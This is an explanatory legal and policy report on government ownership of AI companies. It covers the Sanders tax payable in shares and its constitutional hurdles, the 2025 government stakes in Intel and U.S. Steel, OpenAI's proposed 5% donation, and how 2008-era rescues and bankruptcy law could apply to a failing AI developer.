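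In *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a tax paid in kind. Maryland required oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells, which it put back on the oyster beds to help young oysters grow. The Court held that this was not a taking, because the state could have demanded the same percentage in money and the result for the packer was "not materially different". Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a tax in corporate stock "readily fits within this paradigm".

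Their essay does not discuss the most serious obstacle, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the 2015 raisin case. Officials had demanded 47% of the farmers' crop in one year, close to the bill's 50%. The Court found a clear physical taking, although the farmers kept a right to any profit on the raisins they handed over. It distinguished the Maryland case by saying that the oysters had belonged to the state, whereas raisins "are private property". That is a doubtful reading of the 1929 opinion, because the Court had reasoned from the power to demand money, and some of the oysters came from Virginia and New Jersey. But *Horne* is the newer decision, and Anthropic's shares, like the raisins, are private property.

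The bill's defenders could still distinguish *Horne* because the raisin scheme was a marketing regulation, not a tax. The Court has said that taxes are not takings, though it has never fixed the boundary between them. *Sharing the Algorithm* adds that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of the old ones and does not confiscate them. That is formally true, but shareholders would answer that losing half of every dividend and vote is the same to them as losing half their shares.

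*Sharing the Algorithm* identifies fungibility as the biggest hurdle. On one reading of the Court's cases, the government is taxing when it demands money or something equivalent, and taking when it demands a particular thing. Investors treat listed shares much like cash, but no court has ruled on whether they are fungible. Maryland's law valued the shells at their market price and let the state choose money instead. S. 4825 sets the tax in shares, with no dollar amount and no option to pay in cash. Anthropic's Class A stock might pass this test because it trades every day. The second Class T share would be hard to defend, since nobody has ever traded one and its only value is the power to choose directors.

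The article also uses three tests from Glogower (2024). A payment looks more like a taking if it falls on particular people rather than a broad group, concerns particular property, or gives the government something it has a particular use for. The bill's broad definitions help it on the first test, because a law that also covers chipmakers and data centre owners does not single out Anthropic. The bill does worse on the second. On the third, the result is mixed, because the payments to the public resemble ordinary spending but the votes are for directing specific companies.

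The bill would probably be harder to defend in court than a tax assessed in dollars that companies could choose to pay in listed shares. But under such a tax, a company could pay in cash and keep the government off its board, so the requirement to hand over shares both makes the bill legally vulnerable and gives the public a say. If the courts ruled that the levy was a taking, they might block it or, as with the northeastern railways, let it stand and leave the owners to sue for compensation. On Sanders's own estimate, that compensation could come to $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

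### Direct taxes and retroactivity

The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. A tax on owning property is direct. Apportioning a tax on AI companies would be absurd, because states with few such companies would need a far higher rate than California. *Sharing the Algorithm* concedes that its proposed tax could pass as an excise in form but would look like a property tax in economic effect.

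The exception for income taxes would not help much, because the levy does not depend on income. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on shareholders for their foreign companies' undistributed profits, but the majority said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax holdings or net worth. The bill's lawyers would therefore have to show that it taxes an activity. They could point out that a company with no AI business owes nothing, and that the Court treats even the estate tax, which depends on a person's total wealth, as an excise on transferring property at death. The challengers would reply that a company's total stock is a strange measure of its AI activity, since a firm just over the $200 million threshold would pay the same 50% as one with a hundred times the revenue.

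Retroactivity looks like a smaller problem. The bill covers companies with an AI business in any tax year that began after 31 December 2025. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994) the Court allowed a tax change that reached back a little over a year, so a version of the bill passed in early 2027 might survive if it kept that date. Owners would have a stronger complaint about losing half of the value they built up before anyone proposed the tax. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) the Court struck down a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it left the coal business, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why.

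The Congressional Research Service briefly warns Congress in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but it does not predict who would win.

### Would it damage the industry?

Critics expect the bill to slow AI development. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and deprive consumers of new products. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* also opposes the bill. *Sharing the Algorithm* accepts that investment would fall and that public representatives might delay some projects, but judges these drawbacks smaller than the harms of AI. Someone who thinks the race to build more powerful models is dangerous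 might count the delay as a benefit. The continuing levy is harder to justify on that ground, because it would also discourage companies from raising money for safety work or paying staff in shares.

Analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad. To counter this, the bill would treat a foreign company as American for tax purposes if it buys a US AI company and the US company's old shareholders end up owning more than half of the buyer. The same applies to a foreign buyer that is still run mainly from the United States and has a quarter of its staff, assets or income there. These rules would not stop researchers from leaving to start a new company in London or Toronto.

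Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the comparison with the oil-funded wealth funds of Norway and Alaska because those governments already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). By the bill's reasoning, AI is also a public resource because developers trained it on humanity's books, code and conversations. That is a reasonable ground for making AI companies pay something, but it does not explain why the US Treasury should collect the payment, since the people who wrote the training data live all over the world and own the copyright in much of it.

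Half of any fall in the companies' value would come out of the fund. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But households would come to rely on the fund's annual payment, so this exposure would worsen the conflict between owning and regulating companies that Huddleston and DeHaven warn about.

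### The bill's prospects

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action by August and no sponsor besides Sanders. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under Republican control. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the next Congress would need a new bill.

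Sanders would also need the House of Representatives to start the bill, because the Constitution requires tax bills to begin there. The Senate got around this in 1909 by adding the corporation tax to a House tariff bill, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Flint*. President Trump could veto any such law until January 2029. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Trump said he liked the idea of public ownership, but that he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement instead.

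## How do governments obtain shares and vetoes by agreement?

An agreement with a company avoids most of the constitutional objections to Senator Sanders's tax, because an owner who chooses to sell or give away property has no claim under the Takings Clause. The Trump administration used agreements in 2025 to acquire shares in a chipmaker and a mining company, and a golden share in a steelmaker. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes this as a marked change. From the 1950s until then, the federal government generally held shares in private companies only during rescues and planned to sell them once the crisis passed.

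### Three deals in 2025

The administration has not published a detailed legal basis for any of the three deals, so the statutes in this table are the ones Harrell infers from the terms.

| | U.S. Steel (June) | MP Materials (July) | Intel (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | One golden share | Preferred stock and warrants, together worth 15% of the company | Ordinary shares, 9.9% of the company |
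| Statute | Section 721 of the DPA, on foreign purchases of American companies | Title III of the DPA | CHIPS Act, which funds American chip factories |
| What the government received | A permanent veto over moving the company abroad, cutting promised investment or relocating jobs | Part ownership of a supplier of rare earth metals, used in magnets for weapons and motors | Shares at more than $4 below the market price, but no board seat |
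| What the company received | Permission for its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel | $400 million, a guaranteed minimum price and a buyer for its magnets | Faster payment of $8.9 billion in federal awards, and release from most of the conditions |

Foreign purchases of American companies go before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies. The president can block a purchase that threatens national security, and in January 2025 President Biden blocked the sale of U.S. Steel. Trump allowed it that June on condition that the government got its golden share. The law lets the committee "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk. Officials had previously used contracts for this, for example to make a buyer keep customers' data in the United States, but Harrell found nothing in the wording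 that rules out a share. The companies could have refused the condition by abandoning the sale.

The government soon threatened to use its veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and then reversed the decision. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. The government owns no ordinary shares in U.S. Steel and receives no dividends from it. Chinese state funds hold comparable special shares in some technology companies.

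The Intel deal is harder to reconcile with its statute. When Congress was debating the CHIPS Act funding in 2022, Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed making every recipient give the government shares or warrants, but the Senate did not adopt this. The Biden administration then awarded Intel nearly $8 billion to build factories, plus about $3 billion from the Defense Department. By 2025 Intel had repeatedly delayed its new plant in Ohio, and the government could probably have tried to recover money. Instead, the Commerce Department paid Intel sooner and excused it from most of its obligations in return for the shares.

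Harrell thinks this complies with the Act's wording but probably not its purpose. The Act lets the department make "other transactions" on whatever terms it considers appropriate, and does not prohibit taking shares. But Congress wanted factories built, and the government gave up some of its power to insist on that. The stake has been profitable so far. Trump put the gain at about $50 billion in June 2026 and about $60 billion in September.

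MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, had the simplest deal. The president can use Title III "without regard to the limitations of existing law", as long as Congress has appropriated the money. For ten years, the government will pay the difference whenever the market price of the company's main product falls below $110 a kilogram. This promise may be worth more to the company than the $400 million it received for its shares.

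### Does one statute allow the stake, and does another forbid it?

Harrell, a lawyer who served in the Biden White House, asks whether a statute can be read to allow any such deal and whether another prohibits it.

Very few statutes mention shares, so officials mostly rely on broad wording about grants, contracts and conditions. The clearest exception is the law that created the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) in 2018. This federal agency finances projects abroad, and Congress let it buy shares "as a minority investor", so it can never own most of a company. The law also lets it "otherwise acquire" shares. Harrell suggests that the DFC could therefore hold shares that a company gave up in a deal with a different agency. A court might object to the DFC holding shares in a San Francisco AI laboratory, because the agency exists to promote economic development in poorer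 countries.

The main statute that might forbid a stake is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. It allows a federal agency to "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises this. Congress wanted to stop departments from setting up companies to escape the rules on public spending. In the 1990s government lawyers thought the Act might bar agencies from acquiring shares, especially controlling ones. In 1998 Congress's auditors concluded that the Federal Communications Commission had broken the Act by arranging the creation of a corporation to subsidise internet connections for schools.

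The only court to consider the Act's scope was more lenient. It suggested using the test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway. The justices treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by a special law to serve public aims and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Intel does not come close to meeting that test, and neither would OpenAI if the government held 5% of it.

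If Anthropic's trust voluntarily gave the government its single Class T share, the government would own almost none of the company's value but could choose most of the directors, the power that mattered most in the Amtrak case. Congress did not create Anthropic, as it did Amtrak, but an agency that accepted the share without a new Act of Congress would still be taking a large legal risk, particularly if it then used Anthropic to do government work.

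Harrell notes that officials might try to avoid the 1945 Act by using Title III of the DPA, which permits them to disregard existing law. They would have to find that the deal expanded the country's capacity to produce something needed for national defence. That is easy to show for a rare earth mine but harder for an AI developer that can already raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors.

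Opponents can also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress. This argument seems weak against a 9.9% stake in one chipmaker and much stronger against a programme to acquire part of every leading AI company.

### Why companies seldom sue

Courts may never rule on these legal doubts. Harrell sees the question of who would sue as a potential advantage for the government, because a company that has just agreed to a deal is unlikely to ask a court to cancel it. He lists other possible plaintiffs: a company that lost a grant or licence after refusing to hand over shares, a competitor of the company that agreed, or a shareholder whose holding shrank. Each would face procedural hurdles, including the need to show a specific injury. Ordinary taxpayers usually cannot sue merely because they think the government is spending money unlawfully.

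A company may also agree because it fears what the government will do if it refuses. On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Fifteen days later Intel gave the government shares in the company, and Tan kept his job. Trump described the bargain in Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026): "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10 percent of the company".

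The law's main protection against forced consent is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. It bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have refused outright. The Supreme Court has developed the doctrine for property mainly in cases about building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a family rebuild a beach house only if they let the public walk across the beachfront part of their land. The Court held that such a condition must be connected to the harm the permit system exists to prevent. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the harm.

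In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), officials denied a Florida landowner a permit after he refused their terms. The US Supreme Court held that he could still challenge the demand, and that the same limits applied to demands for money. A company that received an improper demand for shares could therefore refuse and go to court without handing them over first.

If the Commerce Department had offered to withdraw its June 2026 export-control letter in exchange for 5% of Anthropic's stock, the demand would have failed the *Nollan* test, because that stake would do nothing to keep the company's models away from foreign military intelligence services. A veto over sending model weights abroad would probably have passed, because it addresses that danger. Anthropic could also have cited the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids the government to charge a fee for considering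 a licence application, though the government would have replied that a share is not a fee.

Anthropic's argument might fail because courts have rarely applied the *Nollan* test outside land use, and a judge might not extend it to export licences. The argument would be weaker still if the government were offering money. A company can usually turn down a subsidy if it dislikes the terms, and Congress and its agencies have wide freedom to decide what they want in return for public funds. Intel's complaint would have been that officials threatened its existing awards and its chief executive, not that they asked for shares.

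Even a company with a good case has reasons to settle. Because frontier models age quickly, a developer that wins in court after a year may have lost more than 5% of its value in the meantime. Nvidia accepted a similar bargain in August 2025, when it agreed to give the government part of its revenue from some chip sales to China in return for export licences. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, but Nvidia had little to gain from a lawsuit that might have ended the sales altogether.

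### OpenAI's proposal

Unlike Intel, AI companies suggested government stakes themselves. According to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*, OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea with the Trump administration in early 2025 and wanted several AI companies to donate shares to start a fund.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. The fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses using AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. As The Decoder pointed out, the paper left companies and policymakers to work out where the money would come from. OpenAI's web page introducing the paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Anthropic had also proposed national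 wealth funds with stakes in AI. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders quoted both companies in support of a bill that would take far more from them than either had offered.

On 5 June, three days after Sanders announced that bill, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. He cited the Intel deal and said that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the companies. He expected people to like AI better if they profited from it. He said he had spoken to all the companies and that the big ones would probably come to the White House the following week. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%.

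The most specific offer became public on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Under the proposal, other leading American developers would also give 5%, and a single government body would hold all the shares. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) valued OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary.

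OpenAI could not commit its rivals. On the same day, a source told Reuters reporters Freifeld and Alper that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement in June that he had spoken to all the companies, unless he discussed something vaguer with Anthropic.

### What a gift of shares would require

NBC Palm Springs reported that an arrangement on this scale would probably need an Act of Congress. A federal department may be able to accept a gift of OpenAI's shares under its existing powers, but Trump could not send citizens a dividend from the shares on his own authority. By law, money that an agency receives normally goes to the Treasury, and under the Constitution it can leave the Treasury only when Congress appropriates it.

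Axios mentioned that the shares could also go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A company could in principle give to the accounts directly, without going through the Treasury. But until the child turns 18, the law allows the accounts to hold only low-cost funds that track a broad index of American shares, so Congress would have to amend it before they could hold a block of OpenAI stock.

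OpenAI's board would also have to justify the gift to its investors. Delaware lets companies donate to public causes, and its courts have upheld gifts of a reasonable size, but they have not considered one worth $42.6 billion. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than most to make such a gift. They could also argue that the gift was good for business because it might head off a proposal like Sanders's 50%, and that argument would probably work in court.

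### Has any AI company handed over shares?

No AI laboratory had announced a transfer of shares to the US government by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of July, the White House had released no details of its discussions. At the end of September, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). AI companies' 3 December commitments to the White House concern auditors and safety controls, not shares.

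A secret transfer of shares to a government is unlikely. Listed companies such as Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta must tell investors within days if they privately issue more than 1% of their shares. OpenAI has no such duty yet, but it would have to disclose a government stake in its prospectus when it lists.

Some foreign governments own shares in the leading laboratories. Investment funds that belong to Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore bought them in ordinary funding rounds, on much the same terms as other investors. The US government could do the same if Congress gave it the money.

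### Should a regulator own part of what it regulates?

The case for stakes rests mainly on fairness. If AI makes a few companies enormously rich while eliminating other people's jobs, a public shareholding gives everyone some of the gains. Harrell similarly argues that when taxpayers share the risk of a new technology through subsidies, it seems fair that they should share the profit. A voluntary stake also leaves the founders in control and would be far less vulnerable in court than a tax paid in stock.

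The amounts on offer are small, however. If the government held OpenAI's 5% and paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $6 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at the $1.4 trillion it hoped to be worth when it listed, would raise this to about $17. Alaska pays each resident around $1,000. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post about the proposal, argues that 5% is a bad bargain because the fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage that AI would do.

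Lichtenberg raised a different objection in June, that a stake in companies losing so much money would amount to a bailout. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. This objection applies to shares the government buys. Donated shares would cost it nothing, although ministers and voters who saw OpenAI as partly theirs might find it harder to let the company fail.

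The most serious objection is that owning shares creates a conflict of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Federal officials are already deciding which customers may use new models. Shortly before news of OpenAI's offer broke, the White House asked the company to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI, its holding would have lost value whenever such a decision lowered the share price.

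The conflict of interest between owning shares in a company and regulating it can be overstated. The federal government already has an interest in the profits of every American company, because it taxes them at 21%, and it still regulates drugs and aircraft. A holding of $42.6 billion is well under 1% of what it spends in a year, so no sensible official would ignore a dangerous model to protect it. But a president can take personal credit for a rising share price, which nobody does for corporation tax receipts. Trump has repeatedly quoted the government's paper profit on Intel, and joked that he should have been a stockbroker.

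A second problem is that a stake in only one laboratory would give officials a reason to favour it over its competitors. OpenAI's plan for every leading developer to contribute the same percentage would reduce that bias, but it would also give the government an interest in the whole industry's prosperity, and so a reason to resist any rule that slowed all of the companies at once. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, worries instead about what a future Democratic administration would do with the shares.

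The government could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to an independent fund with no power over policy, or by holding them without votes. It could also ask for a veto instead of a financial stake. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would pay no dividend, so officials would gain nothing from a higher share price, and its terms could cover specific dangers, such as a sale of model weights to a foreign buyer. The government could use the foreign-investment law to demand a golden share only when a foreign transaction is involved. Since 2018 the law has covered some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. An AI company that wanted a large investment from SoftBank or a Gulf state on those terms might therefore have to accept a government veto.

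## What could a government do if an AI company were failing?

OpenAI could suggest its own terms for a government stake because private investors were still willing to fund it. A company that cannot pay its bills has far less choice. Its shares are worth little, so a state that takes them owes little compensation. The company's directors may also accept almost any conditions from a lender who can keep it running. If the company files for bankruptcy, a judge can approve the sale of the whole business over its shareholders' objections.

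A company can run out of money while it still owns more than it owes. The High Court explained this in *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), a case about the British bank Northern Rock. A company is insolvent on its balance sheet if its debts exceed its assets, and insolvent on a cash-flow basis if it cannot pay its debts on time. Northern Rock's assets exceeded its debts when its cash ran out. An AI developer with valuable models could fail in the same way if investors stopped funding it while it still had to pay for rented computers.

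### Four takeovers in the financial crisis

The American and British governments took control of several large companies in 2008 and 2009, using a different legal instrument each time.

| Company | Legal instrument | What the government got | What the old shareholders kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, a bank (February 2008) | An Act of Parliament | All the shares | Nothing |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage firms (September 2008) | Conservatorship | Full control, and shares that ranked ahead of everyone else's | Their shares, but from 2012 almost no prospect of profit |
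| AIG, an insurer (September 2008) | An emergency loan from the central bank | 79.9% of the equity and a new chief executive | About a fifth of the company |
| General Motors, a carmaker (July 2009) | A sale through bankruptcy | About 61% of a new company | Nothing |

AIG had in effect insured other firms' mortgage investments, and in September 2008 those firms demanded cash that it did not have. Over one weekend its estimated needs rose from at most $18 billion to more than $75 billion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, offered $85 billion under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It charged 12% interest, when other troubled institutions were paying about 3.5%, and demanded the equity as well. All but one of AIG's directors voted to accept, because they thought bankruptcy would be worse. The shareholders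 did not vote on the deal.

Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Act let the Federal Reserve charge interest but not take a borrower's shares or run its business. A lawyer at the firm advising the Federal Reserve had written during the takeover that the government was "on thin ice". Wheeler nevertheless awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless. He also refused to base damages on the share price after the rescue, because the government's loan had propped it up. He found it troubling that a government could save a company this way and impose almost any terms without having to pay damages.

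The Federal Reserve (2015) replied that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective". Both sides appealed, and in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided only who could sue. The judges reasoned that if AIG had issued too many shares for too little, AIG was the injured party, so the claim belonged to the company, and its board had refused to bring it. They threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether he was right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records. By then AIG had repaid the loan, and the government had sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

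Starr asked the appeal judges to treat the new shares as if officials had seized four out of every five existing ones. They refused, because issuing new shares dilutes every holder equally and takes nothing directly from any of them. That reasoning would help defenders of Senator Sanders's tax, which also relies on new shares. If a court applied it, investors might have to depend on the company's board to sue.

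The rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a firmer legal basis. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency and let it put either firm into conservatorship. The agency did so with both that September, and the Treasury promised each up to $100 billion in return for senior shares with a fixed dividend. In 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced that dividend with a requirement that each firm hand over its entire net worth every quarter, apart from a small reserve. The two firms drew about $190 billion from the Treasury and eventually paid it about $300 billion. Nielson (2021) quotes a remark from the Supreme Court hearing on these payments that "it's nationalizing the company".

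The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the shareholders' main argument, that the agency had exceeded its powers, in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Howe (2021), in *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants*, explains that the 2008 law let the conservator act for the public's benefit even when this was not best for the firms, and barred courts from restraining it. The Court also held, seven to two, that Congress could not protect the agency's director from dismissal by the president, but this did not undo the payments. The shareholders' one notable success came in 2023, when a Washington jury awarded them about $612 million for breach of an implied promise in their share contracts.

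Officials described the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as temporary, but they are now 18 years old. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reported in October that the government would not reduce its control soon, and *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in November.

General Motors got its first emergency loans in December 2008, after Congress failed to pass a rescue for carmakers. President George W. Bush used the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a fund that Congress had created that October to buy assets from "financial institutions", a term that does not obviously cover carmakers. Some Indiana pension funds that had lent to Chrysler objected, but an appeal court held that they had no standing to raise the point, and the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside as moot.

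GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with a judge's approval, free of most old debts and without a shareholder vote. The Treasury set up a new company, which bought the brands, the better factories and the contracts it wanted, paying mostly by cancelling GM's debts to the government. The sale closed within six weeks. A trust for retired workers' health care received 17.5% of the new company, Canadian governments about 12%, and the old company's creditors 10% and some warrants. The old company kept the unwanted plants and many of the lawsuits. The Treasury put in about $50 billion and had lost more than $10 billion of it when it sold its last shares in 2013.

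### Paying as if there had been no rescue

Northern Rock's nationalisation is the clearest example of a state refusing to pay shareholders for value that its own support had created. The bank financed its mortgages by borrowing from other financial firms, which stopped lending in August 2007. When news of its emergency loan from the Bank of England leaked in September, depositors withdrew £4.45 billion in three days. By the end of the year, the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion. Two private bidders wanted public support to continue, so Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, and the Treasury took ownership of all its shares on 22 February 2008.

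The shares had last traded at 90 pence, which valued the bank at about £379 million. But the Act required the independent valuer, Andrew Caldwell, to assume that all special public assistance had ended and would not return, and an order made under the Act required him to assume that the bank was no longer a going concern. On those assumptions, he decided that the shares were worth nothing.

About 150,000 small shareholders lost their investment, as did two hedge funds that had bought nearly 20% of the bank after the rescue began. They argued that the government had acquired a valuable business and expected to profit from it. They also pointed out that shareholders in Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, which received more than £60 billion of secret support the following year, had not lost everything. The High Court and the Court of Appeal ruled against them, and the European Court of Human Rights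 unanimously rejected their complaint in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012). It accepted that giving shareholders the value created by a public loan would encourage other banks to take risks and rely on a rescue. A separate challenge to Caldwell's figure also failed, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013).

Congress could not dictate a valuation like this, because courts decide what compensation is just under the Takings Clause. But Wheeler reached much the same result without such a statute, citing a Supreme Court statement that the government need not pay for "value which the government itself created". If an AI developer had been relying on Treasury loans to stay in business, its shareholders would probably get little for their shares in either country.

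### Which of these tools still exist?

The US government could not use most of its 2008 rescue tools to save an AI company today. Congress amended section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act in 2010, so the Federal Reserve can no longer design an emergency loan for a single failing company and must open its emergency lending programmes to a broad group of solvent borrowers. The Treasury's power to make new purchases under the Troubled Asset Relief Program ended the same year. The Federal Housing Finance Agency can act as conservator only for housing finance institutions.

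The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the orderly liquidation authority for failing financial companies. It lets the Treasury secretary, on the recommendation of regulators, hand such a company to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which normally deals with failed banks. Apart from bank holding companies and firms already under Federal Reserve supervision, the authority covers only companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities. Anthropic and OpenAI earn theirs by selling access to models, so it would not cover them, though it might cover a lender that failed after financing too many data centres. The Act also requires the agency to close the company down, whereas a government that rescued an AI developer would usually want it to keep operating.

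Title III of the Defense Production Act allows loans to industry, but its rules require a reasonable assurance of repayment, which a failing company would struggle to give. Congress could instead pass a law for one company or industry. Harrell's examples are the 1980 rescue of Chrysler, which gave the government warrants that it sold at a profit three years later, and the support for airlines in 2020 and 2021, which also came with warrants. Without a new law, a failing AI company would go into ordinary bankruptcy.

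### What would happen to the weights and the computing contracts?

The government cannot simply place a company in bankruptcy. The company's directors usually file, or several unpaid creditors can ask a court to start the case. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11, the company's managers normally stay in charge, and creditors must stop trying to collect old debts. The company needs a loan to keep operating, and the lender gets repaid early and can set strict conditions. The Treasury lent GM about $30 billion in this way, which gave it great influence over the sale of GM's assets.

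A developer's model weights, code and trade secrets would be available to creditors, and anyone who had lent against the weights would have first claim on their value. The company would try to sell to the highest bidder, so a government that wanted the weights could buy them, perhaps cheaply if newer models had overtaken them. The government could also block a sale to a foreign buyer under the foreign-investment law. A trustee who found no buyer could not always abandon dangerous property. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a case about a site contaminated with waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in breach of a state law that protected public health or safety. No such law yet explicitly covers discarded model weights.

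Bankruptcy would help a buyer most by letting it avoid unwanted computing contracts. Under Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, the company can keep contracts that are still running, if it pays any arrears, and reject the others. The cloud companies could claim damages for each rejected contract, less what they could earn by renting the machines to someone else, and those claims would usually rank with those of other unsecured creditors. A government that bought all of Anthropic's shares would take on all of the company's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, but one that bought the business through a bankruptcy sale could choose which to take.

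If Anthropic rejected a large part of its commitments in bankruptcy, its cloud suppliers, including Amazon and Google, might become its largest creditors. Creditors vote on any plan to reorganise a bankrupt company and often end up owning it. A government that did not want Google to acquire a rival's models this way would have to outbid it, use competition law or provide the rescue loan itself.

When a bankrupt company rejects a licence it has granted for its technology, the customer can generally keep using that technology as it stood when the bankruptcy case began. If OpenAI went bankrupt and rejected Microsoft's licence, Microsoft could probably keep the technology it already had, but might lose its right to later models.

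A sale would also bypass the special shares that protect Anthropic and OpenAI from a takeover. The trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share would stay with the old, nearly empty company, and the new owner could adopt any share structure. No other American procedure offers a government that result so cheaply. But AI researchers could leave for a competitor before the judge approved the sale, whereas GM's new owners could count on most of its workers staying because there were few other jobs in 2009.

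### Turning failed companies into public laboratories

In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the stock market rejects them. They argue that the companies may be useful to the public without ever being profitable, because leading models are much alike and competitors give away models that are only months behind. Each company's research would become something like a national laboratory under Congress, and its computing would be run like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and researchers would have to accept civil service pay or leave.

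Taking over an insolvent AI company is legally easier than it looks, because its shareholders would be owed little and a bankruptcy sale would transfer the business without them. But a company can still be solvent after its share price falls. If Anthropic's market value fell from $1.4 trillion to $200 billion and it could still pay its bills, a government that took it over would owe its shareholders $200 billion.

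Events since August have also gone against the prediction. Anthropic has roughly $200 billion in cash, including the proceeds of its November listing. That covers about a quarter of its computing commitments, so it needs its revenue to grow or investors to keep funding it. OpenAI's position is less clear because it filed for its listing confidentially, but its internal documents reportedly projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028 and a profit in 2029.

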